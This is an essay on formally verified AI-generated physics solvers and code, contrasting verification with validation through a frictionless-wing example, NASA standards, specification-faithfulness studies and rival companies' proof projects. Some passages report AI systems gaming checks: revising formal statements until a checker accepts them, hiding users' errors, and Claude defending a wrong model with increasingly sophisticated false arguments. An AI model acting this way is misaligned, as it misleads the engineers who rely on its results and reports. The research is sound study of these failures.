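Someone has to decide which kind of equivalence a GPU kernel needs, because a prover can't. Proofs about solvers depend on similar decisions. The main objection to proof-backed code is that a proof can be valid even when it proves the wrong statement, and a better prover doesn't fix this. In *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, Fedorin (2026) calls a specification's fidelity to its purpose "entirely separate" from a program's adherence to that specification.

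### A wing without friction

Suppose an engineer asks for the lift and drag on a wing at 60 metres per second. In the same invented notation as before, the language model might return this for a one-metre-wide slice of the wing:

```
equations   compressible Euler
shape       wing section, 2.5 m from front to back
inflow      60 m/s at 2 degrees
method      Roe with entropy fix
prove       mass, momentum and energy balance in every cell
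            no wave crosses more than one cell per step
output      lift, drag
```

The Euler equations leave out viscosity, the internal friction of the air. Real air sticks to the wing, and its speed rises from zero at the surface to roughly 60 metres per second across a layer a few centimetres thick or less. This layer drags on each square metre of the surface with a force of

τ = μ ∂u/∂y

where μ is the viscosity and y is the distance from the surface. A standard formula for turbulent flow along a flat plate gives an average τ of about 6.5 newtons per square metre here. The slice has about 5 square metres of surface, counting top and bottom, so the friction drag is about 32 newtons.

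In the Euler equations, air slides freely along the wing. Their exact answer for the drag on this slice is zero, a result known since the eighteenth century as d'Alembert's paradox. Both properties on the "prove" lines can still hold. Even if the software were proved to compute the drag to within 1 newton of the exact solution, its answer would still be about 32 newtons too low.

More computing power could make the mistake harder to recognize. On a coarse grid, the solver's blurring produces false drag, which an engineer could take for friction. A finer grid removes this false drag, so the computed drag settles towards zero and the run passes the usual test of whether the answer depends on the grid.

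The same specification could suit a different question. An engineer who only wants the lift at a small angle might deliberately choose the Euler equations because they take much less computation to solve.

### Verification and validation

Engineers call the two tasks verification (solving the equations correctly) and validation (solving the right equations). NASA's current standard for models and simulations defines verification as determining how far a simulation complies with its requirements and specifications, and validation as determining how accurately it represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses" (NASA, 2024). The wing specification can therefore be valid for lift but invalid for drag. Of the layers of error described earlier, validation deals with the gap between the real wing and the equations.

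NASA further distinguishes implementation verification from solution verification. Implementation verification checks that the program contains everything in the design and nothing more. Lanyon AI promises something close to this. Solution verification checks that the simulation runs without errors and reaches its accuracy goals, and NASA expects it each time someone uses the simulation. The 2025 proofs cover only part of solution verification because they don't show how large the error can be.

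Validation also has two parts. In conceptual validation, people judge whether the design represents reality well enough for its purpose, which they can do before anyone writes code. In empirical validation, they judge the working simulation, normally against measurements. They should notice the missing viscosity in the conceptual step if the engineer has recorded what the simulation is for.

NASA requires such records for simulations that support critical decisions, meaning those that could significantly affect human safety or the success of a mission. For the wing, they might look like this:

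| Required record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Intended use, including the decision it informs | Choose an engine from the drag at cruising speed |
| Assumptions, with reasons and consequences | No viscosity, to save computing time, so the drag excludes friction |
| Equations solved | Compressible Euler |
| Units and coordinate frames | Newtons, with drag measured along the incoming air |
| Acceptance criteria | Drag within 5% of wind tunnel measurements |

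The first two rows together show the problem. A Lanyon specification could supply the equations and units automatically, but the engineer has to supply the intended use.

NASA (2026) explains in its companion handbook that the standard specifies what people must do and leaves the method to each engineering discipline. A formal proof could therefore be evidence of verification, but it could not replace validation. The handbook grew out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, in which investigators called for simulations to be better developed, documented and operated.

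The handbook's nuclear engineering references include a 1988 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on a "phenomena identification and ranking table". Experts list the physical effects that could matter in a particular event and rank them by importance. The event in that report was a large loss of coolant from a reactor. A similar table for the drag on a wing would have friction near the top, and anyone could compare the table with the chosen equations.

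### How often formal statements go wrong

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions have become the bottleneck now that AI can write proofs easily. They work at Runtime Verification, which does this kind of work for clients, so they have a commercial interest in the argument, but their examples are good. In one, researchers asked Claude for a formal specification of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines using a method called Raft. Claude returned essentially the specification printed in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. A physics model could fail in the same way if it described a textbook shock tube when the engineer's tube has an unusual valve.

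The error rates have fallen quickly. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations by an agent based on GPT-5.2, but only 57.7% also passed a test of whether they meant the same as the original, and human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference was real errors. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each passed on 83% of the statements without any tools. A review attributed only 4 of their 54 rejected translations to the models and most of the rest to the judges, so the confirmed errors come to about 1% of their translations.

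Research papers are harder to translate faithfully than textbooks. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), experts judged 473 of 494 translated items faithful to their papers. Lean had accepted the other 21 too, with no gaps in the proofs.

Specifications for programs are closer to Lanyon's task. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave models 581 competition programming problems and asked only for formal specifications. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote faithful specifications for 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models did so for 51% to 58%. Newer models probably do better. The researchers illustrate a typical mistake with a program that should find the first 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. If the specification requires only that the program find a 20, a program that returns the last one passes.

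These figures mostly concern requests that are correct to begin with. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, deliberately introduced errors into steps of mathematical reasoning, and then tested whether the formal versions kept them. One altered step claims that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 · 5 = 45. A system called Kimina translated the false step like this:

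```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ restricts x to whole numbers, and no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an assumption that can never hold, so Lean will accept a proof. When the statement gave the correct answer, 45, Kimina had let x be any real number. All four specialised translators often turned false statements into provable ones, and those that were best at translating correct statements did so most often. General-purpose models did so much less often.

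An engineer's request can contain mistakes too, and the safest response is to report them. Feedback from a checker can lead a model to hide them instead. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, experts found unfaithful translations of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the statement, so the system revised it until Lean accepted it, which corrected the student's error. Zhang's team found a related effect in their agent. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the increase in accepted code, but nearly half of that increase was code that failed the test of meaning.

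Lanyon's agent may face the same pressure when it revises a specification after a failed proof. The company could reduce this pressure by letting the agent change only the numerical method at that point and having it ask the engineer about any other change.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that when a model writes a specification for a program that already contains a bug, it sometimes copies the bug into the specification, and the verifier then accepts the faulty program. This mistake should be rarer with Lanyon's design, because its model writes the specification before any code exists.

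### Simulations that finish and are wrong

Studies of AI agents that set up ordinary simulations are the closest evidence for physics. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) names four recurring faults in the inputs that language models write:

- The simulator can't accept part of the input.
- Each part is valid, but together they are physically inconsistent or differ from the request, for instance because a material is in the wrong region.
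- A correction breaks something that worked before.
- The simulation runs to the end with the error still in it.

A specification language can largely eliminate the first fault, and it can catch inconsistent combinations if its rules cover them.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, cite an earlier agent, ChatCFD, that completed 82.1% of its test runs but reached only 68.1% on a check of physical fidelity. In their own tests of wind around buildings, an agent passed the structural checks on 28 of 30 tasks. When a separate program recalculated the results from the raw data and compared them with reference values, the agent earned any credit on only 6 tasks. Adding checks while the agent worked raised this to 17.

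In *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), Claude made a mistake much like the missing viscosity while modelling a gas that deposits material on a surface. Deposition should slow as the surface fills, so its rate needs a factor of 1 − θ, where θ is the fraction already covered. Claude left the factor out, although the conversation had repeatedly discussed this slowing. Its model covered 98.5% of the surface within half a second, whereas the corrected model approaches 95% over roughly 100 seconds. When challenged, Claude defended the result with increasingly sophisticated but wrong arguments.

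A solver for the faulty equation could have come with flawless proofs, and they would have made those arguments more persuasive.

### Is a short language easier to check?

Barnett claims in Lanyon AI's press release that the company's languages align intent, specification and code, and there is a reasonable case for part of that claim. The wing specification uses terms that an aerospace engineer already knows. The same content in Lean would be far longer, and the engineer would have to learn Lean.

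A similar design has worked for software that reads network messages. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the written standards for these messages into a small language called 3D, and a verified tool then generates the programs that read them. 3DGen has produced programs for 20 standard formats, including the one computers use to look up internet addresses. But a network standard describes a message in detail, whereas the engineer asked for lift and drag without mentioning viscosity.

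Short formal statements can also be hard to read. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) asked people to translate between English and formulas in linear temporal logic, and found errors in every type of question. *STL* (2023) concludes from experiments that such specifications are not inherently easy for people to interpret, and that experts in formal methods overestimate how easy they are. Engineers know the equations of physics much better than most people know temporal logic, so they may do better with Lanyon's language, but they could be similarly overconfident.

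A condensed language also makes omissions easy to miss. Each line of the wing specification is correct in itself, but the single word "Euler" means that friction is omitted. Lahiri gives a programming example in which expert reviewers labelled as "strong" a specification for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. As in the earlier sorting example, a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification.

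The company could test its claim by planting errors. Engineers would receive a request and a specification, and decide whether the two match. Half the specifications would be correct, because someone who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The others would each contain one error, such as these:

| Planted error | Effect on the result | Would a unit check catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
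| Equations without viscosity | No friction drag | No |
| Angle of 2 radians instead of 2 degrees | The wing meets the air at 115 degrees | Usually not, because angles have no physical dimension |
| A request for 60 knots entered as 60 m/s | Forces nearly four times too large | No, because both are speeds |
| Kinematic viscosity where dynamic viscosity belongs | Friction drag a few per cent too low | Yes |

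Some engineers would see the request in Lanyon's language, some as input files for an established simulator such as OpenFOAM, and some in plain English. Comparing Lanyon only with Lean would be too easy a test, since few engineers use Lean to set up simulations. The organisers should record missed errors, false alarms, time taken and how confident each engineer was.

The study wouldn't have to be large. If engineers caught 80% of the errors in one format and 60% in another, 100 independent judgements of faulty specifications per format would usually be enough to detect the difference. Judgements by the same person aren't fully independent, so 50 engineers reviewing two faulty specifications each would be better than 10 reviewing ten each. The company has not published such a study.

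### Partial remedies

A unit check reliably catches only one of the planted errors, the least harmful one. A unit check can't catch a missing term because all the terms in a sum have the same units, so removing one leaves the rest consistent. Unit checks are still worth having, since they take little effort.

Test cases with known answers are more powerful. If someone replaces the wing with a flat plate, the friction drag should be close to the value from the standard formula, but the Euler specification gives zero. Lahiri also recommends testing a specification by changing a correct output and checking that the specification rejects it. Doubling the wing's reported drag violates neither property on the "prove" lines, so the proofs don't show that the drag, the number that matters most to the engineer, is correct.

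The cases have to be varied. Agarwal and colleagues took some of theirs from programmers who had tried to break each other's solutions, and those cases exposed faulty specifications that the official tests had missed.

An agent could also ask the engineer about a concrete result. A system called TiCoder looks for inputs on which several candidate programs give different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. Lahiri describes a small study in which this raised the share of AI-written programs that 15 professional developers judged correctly from 40% to 84%. For the wing, the agent could write one specification with viscosity and one without, and show that the first gives about 32 newtons of friction drag and the second gives none. The engineer could choose between them without reading any formal language.

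Restating the specification in plain English helps if the text includes what the physical model leaves out, such as "Air slides along the wing without friction. The drag excludes friction." An ordinary program should generate this text from the specification, because a language model might repeat its own misunderstanding. Language models are also unreliable reviewers. When Agarwal and colleagues used one to judge the specifications, it missed 26% of the failures that their tests caught.

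Fixed rules for each type of problem go further. In *CFD Forge*, Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani (2026) replayed 36 recorded states of flow simulations, some with planted faults. A small Gemini model judging the evidence alone accepted 12 of the 13 detectable faults in all three repeats. When fixed numerical checks made the decision, the system accepted none, though the two setups also gave the model different instructions. In another run, the task was to check whether the answer depended on the grid, but nobody had set a limit for how much it could change. The model proposed accepting the result, but the system overruled it and returned "inconclusive".

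Lanyon's language could contain a similar rule, such as a ban on reporting total drag from equations without viscosity. This is probably the best version of Barnett's argument, because every user would benefit from the knowledge experts built into the language. But the experts would have to write rules for each type of flow, and Oza and colleagues demonstrated their full system on only two.

Comparison with experiment is the most direct test of the equations, but it covers only conditions similar to those measured. *PhyNiKCE* (2026) compares simulations of a standard wing section with measured pressures at several angles. With one common turbulence model, the results deviate from the measurements at 15 degrees because that model poorly predicts where air separates from a surface as the pressure rises. The agent had set the model up correctly, and the run was stable and converged. NASA calls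 the range of inputs where a simulation agrees well with its reference data the "domain of validation". An engineer who has tested a wing only at small angles should not assume that this domain extends to 15 degrees.

NASA's definitions allow comparison with a similar system or a more detailed simulation when nobody has built the reactor, but someone then has to judge whether the two are similar in the ways that matter.

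## Other companies and laboratories that use proofs to check AI output

Many groups now pair AI with a proof checker, and they differ in what they prove and when. For the two-line program that moves an amount f of smoke from one cell to another, they could do any of the following:

- Prove a theorem about the mathematics, such as (left − f) + (right + f) = left + right.
- Take the existing program and prove something about it, for instance that it never writes outside its own memory.
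- Generate the program and its proof together, as Lanyon AI aims to do.
- Run the program and check only that run, by comparing the total before and after.

### Proving theorems

The AI company Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a researcher about what to prove next. Mathematicians had expected this to take years. Wiles's proof is 129 pages long, and the Lean version has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

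The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded with Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that stores the theorem statements as a graph linking each one to those it depends on. An agent can pick a statement and prove it without reading millions of lines of other proofs. At the end, a separate program confirmed that the final statement matches Mathlib's version of the theorem. This check guards against errors like the 0³ + 0³ = 0³ example described earlier.

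Harmonic and Axiom, two well-funded start-ups, began with mathematics. Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* describes the company's model Aristotle as the first to produce formally verified solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Axiom has published results in peer-reviewed journals as conventional papers with formal proof certificates, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

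Menlo Ventures, Axiom's lead investor, argues that language models produce plausible output and can never guarantee that it is right, whereas Axiom trains its systems to produce output that Lean has verified. Menlo is right about language models, but Axiom's guarantee comes from Lean, and it applies equally to any proof Lean accepts, whichever model wrote it. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem used a general-purpose model. A specialised model may be cheaper or succeed more often, but its proofs are no more certain.

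### The compiled code of 123 libraries

The largest project on existing code is the subject of Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem. It starts from fuzzing, a kind of testing in which one program feeds random data to another and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. Each test has an entry point, a short function that hands the data to the library:

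```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer can call this function billions of times and still try almost none of the possible inputs. There are 256¹⁰ different ten-byte inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 38 million years.

Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into theorems stating that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved this for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and that Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

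A proof can cover all those inputs because it follows the program's logic and not the data. Suppose a library adds up the bytes it receives:

```
for (i = 0; i < size; i++) total += data[i];
```

The program reads `data[i]` only after checking that `i` is less than `size`, so it never reads past the end of the data, whatever the bytes are. If the programmer had typed `i <= size`, the last pass would read one byte too many. A test could easily miss this error because reading one extra byte often has no visible effect, but the proof would fail at that read.

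In compiled code, even this loop becomes a series of processor instructions, and the proof has to track the contents of memory through all of them, which makes the proofs very long. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, or about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, which is about 33 lines per instruction. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes of a billion lines, so the two are probably counting different things. Nobody has to read the proofs in either case. The work took a few weeks, while Anthropic writes that formal verification used to require years of expert effort.

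Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. OpenNET mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain input made the program write past the end of its allotted memory. For security, fixing these bugs may matter as much as the proofs, because a fix to the source code helps everyone who uses the library, on any processor.

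The theorems apply more narrowly, to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. They assume a fixed amount of memory and a formal model of how Linux behaves. Each program runs as a single thread, with all its library code copied into one file. As Anthropic points out, most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load shared code when the program starts. The company is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with specifications for the ones it could not prove, and has invited others to check them.

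"No crash" is also a weak specification, since a decompression library that always returned an empty file would satisfy it. Claude proved the much stronger property that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the format's published standard.

### A proof for an ordinary processor

Eight days later, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about a program for x86, the kind of processor in most desktop computers and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes this is the first published proof to cover a complete run of an x86 Linux program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems.

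Much of the difficulty comes from code that the programmer didn't write. Before a C program reaches its first line, glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl, the smaller library in Anthropic's study, runs on RISC-V. Some of these instructions belong to `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. The RISC-V version has 14 instructions and 4 branches, while the hand-optimised version that glibc uses on the x86 processor Leip's team chose has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

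Leip argues for working on compiled code because it leaves less to trust. People don't have to trust the compiler, because the theorems are about its output. They still have to trust the proof checker, the model of the processor and the statement of each theorem. But they need to examine the checker and the model only once, and the statements are far shorter than the proofs.

The proof covers a run from when Linux starts the program until the program exits, including memory allocation, input and output. It assumes one specific processor model, a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the program. The theorem also allows the program to crash during start-up, before it reaches the programmer's own code. Zellic states all of this, whereas Lanyon AI doesn't say what "end-to-end" covers for its advection-diffusion solvers.

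### Harmonic's move into software and hardware

Harmonic now uses Aristotle outside mathematics as well, to verify C programs and hardware designs, according to Keles. Hardware is a natural market for proofs because a manufacturer can't fully test a chip before selling it or easily repair it afterward. Even a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. A proof that the circuit returns the correct sum can cover all of them by following the carry from one binary digit to the next.

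Outside engineers also use Aristotle. Klaus and colleagues built a pipeline for cryptographic code in Rust that used two AI provers, Aristotle and Logical Intelligence's Aleph. Separate libraries supply the mathematical definition that the code has to match, so Aristotle only has to find the proof. The published use of Aristotle closest to Lanyon's field is its part in the conjugate gradient proofs described earlier.

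A dedicated prover isn't always necessary. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's software kits, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, including some that depended on the order in which parts of the program ran. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that this doesn't establish that the code is correct, because the model wrote both the formal description and the proofs, and may have left out whatever it didn't understand.

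### Generating code with its proof

Anthropic's study includes an example of Lanyon's approach, in which AI writes a new program together with a proof. Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language. A tool called Verus checked the proof that the interpreter follows the rules of CPython, the standard version of Python.

Those rules also have to be right, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both interpreters and compared the results. The interpreters agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases. Random testing was useful even though a proof already existed, because it tested the specification, which the proof did not do.

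Lanyon AI could do the same with a solver by generating thousands of starting conditions, running both its own program and an established one such as Clawpack on them, and investigating every large difference. Random conditions might miss the frozen jump in Burgers' equation, so the test should also include cases designed to be difficult.

SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) describes Axiom's goal as making sure that AI-generated code is safe, secure and accurate. Safety and security have fairly standard definitions, such as never reading outside the program's memory. Accuracy, however, needs a separate definition for every program, and writing that definition is most of the work for a solver.

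### Checking one answer at a time

Checking a single result, as Mehta did for the logistic equation, takes much less effort than verifying the program that produced it.

Such checks can catch errors that the 2025 proofs would miss. For example, the frozen jump in Burgers' equation creates the energy-like quantity E = u²/2. A program could detect this after one time step by comparing the change in total E with the amount flowing through the two ends. It would still accept a genuine shock, with +1 on the left and −1 on the right. There, E flows in at both ends but the total stays constant, so the shock uses up E, as the entropy condition permits. An engineer could add this check to any solver for the equation.

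### What general provers change for Lanyon

A small specification language keeps statements shorter than they would be in Lean or Rocq, and simple enough for a symbolic prover to handle without an expert's help. The second advantage matters much less now that a general model can write a proof of 13 million lines.

General models can also cover steps that the founders' published work leaves out. With a proof about the compiled program, a user would not have to trust the code generator or the C compiler. The two methods could work together, with Lanyon's generator producing the solver and a general model proving that the compiled version matches the specification.

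Lanyon still has a cost advantage. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about six billion output tokens, or roughly 460 for each line of the finished proof. At a hypothetical price of $20 per million tokens, that comes to $120,000. A proof about a small solver would be far cheaper, but each one would still use tokens, whereas a symbolic prover uses none. Costs are falling, though. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

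Physics solvers also present a problem that the 123 libraries did not. A fuzz test checks that the program doesn't crash, which is the right outcome for every input, so turning the test into a theorem only requires replacing "these inputs" with "all inputs". A solver has a different right answer for each set of starting data, and the developer usually knows that answer only for a few special cases. A test that a smoke cloud ends up in the right place after one second therefore can't be turned into a theorem about turbulence in the same way.

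The general version of such a test would require proving a bound on the error for every permitted starting condition. For equations with shocks, much of the necessary mathematics hasn't been formalized, and for some equations it doesn't exist at all. Claude's no-crash theorems would be of little use as a substitute, because solvers that give wrong answers can also run without crashing, including the one with the frozen jump and one that returns zero everywhere.

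GPU kernels are another gap, because the processor models in Anthropic's and Zellic's work cover a single thread, while a GPU runs thousands at once. A comparable proof for an NVIDIA chip would need a formal model of PTX, the low-level language that NVIDIA's compilers produce, including rules for what happens when two threads use the same memory. It would also need the bounds on rounding error discussed earlier. Lanyon AI wants to work on kernels, so it will need either such a model or a reason to trust the compiler.

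### Funding

Lanyon's rivals have much more money:

| Company | Amount | Round | Date announced | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lanyon AI | $10.6 million | Pre-seed or seed | 17 August 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Harmonic | $120 million | Series C | 25 November 2025 | $1.45 billion |
| Axiom | $200 million | Series A | 12 March 2026 | $1.6 billion |

The table leaves out the reported funding rounds of two other start-ups in the field, Pramaana Labs ($27 million) and Axiomatic AI ($18 million), because neither round is confirmed.

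Harmonic raised $75 million in its Series A and $100 million in its Series B, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Its $120 million Series C brought the total for the three rounds to $295 million. The letters mark successive rounds, and Series A usually follows the seed round. Some reports connect the Series C with January 2026 because the chipmaker Nvidia joined it then (Axios, *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic*, 2026), but the size of the round remained $120 million.

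Axiom's round was about 19 times the size of Lanyon's, and Harmonic's was about 11 times the size. The comparison with Harmonic is a little unfair, since Lanyon was raising its first round and Harmonic its Series C. But Axiom was also at an early stage, and investors valued it at $1.6 billion.

These amounts are evidence of what investors expect to earn. Harmonic's valuation rose from $900 million in July 2025 to $1.45 billion in November, while Lean's standard for accepting a proof did not change. A larger budget can pay for more computing and staff, which may well lead to better products, but a customer has to judge a proof by its statement and assumptions. Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, writes that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that systems with the label can still have bugs.

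The funding gap may matter less than it appears to, because Lanyon AI can pay to use a prover such as Aristotle or Claude instead of training a competing one. Doing so would also give it certificates that customers could check in Lean or Rocq. Other companies can use the same provers, so a strong prover alone won't distinguish Lanyon AI.

The knowledge of simulation that Lanyon's founders have is harder to buy. An engineer could ask a general model to prove that a Roe solver conserves momentum, but would first have to know that this is worth proving and that the solver also needs an entropy fix. With a language that had such requirements built in, the engineer wouldn't need to know them. But the founders have published much of their method, and a rival with a general prover could build on it, starting by repairing the easiest faults in the 2025 rules.
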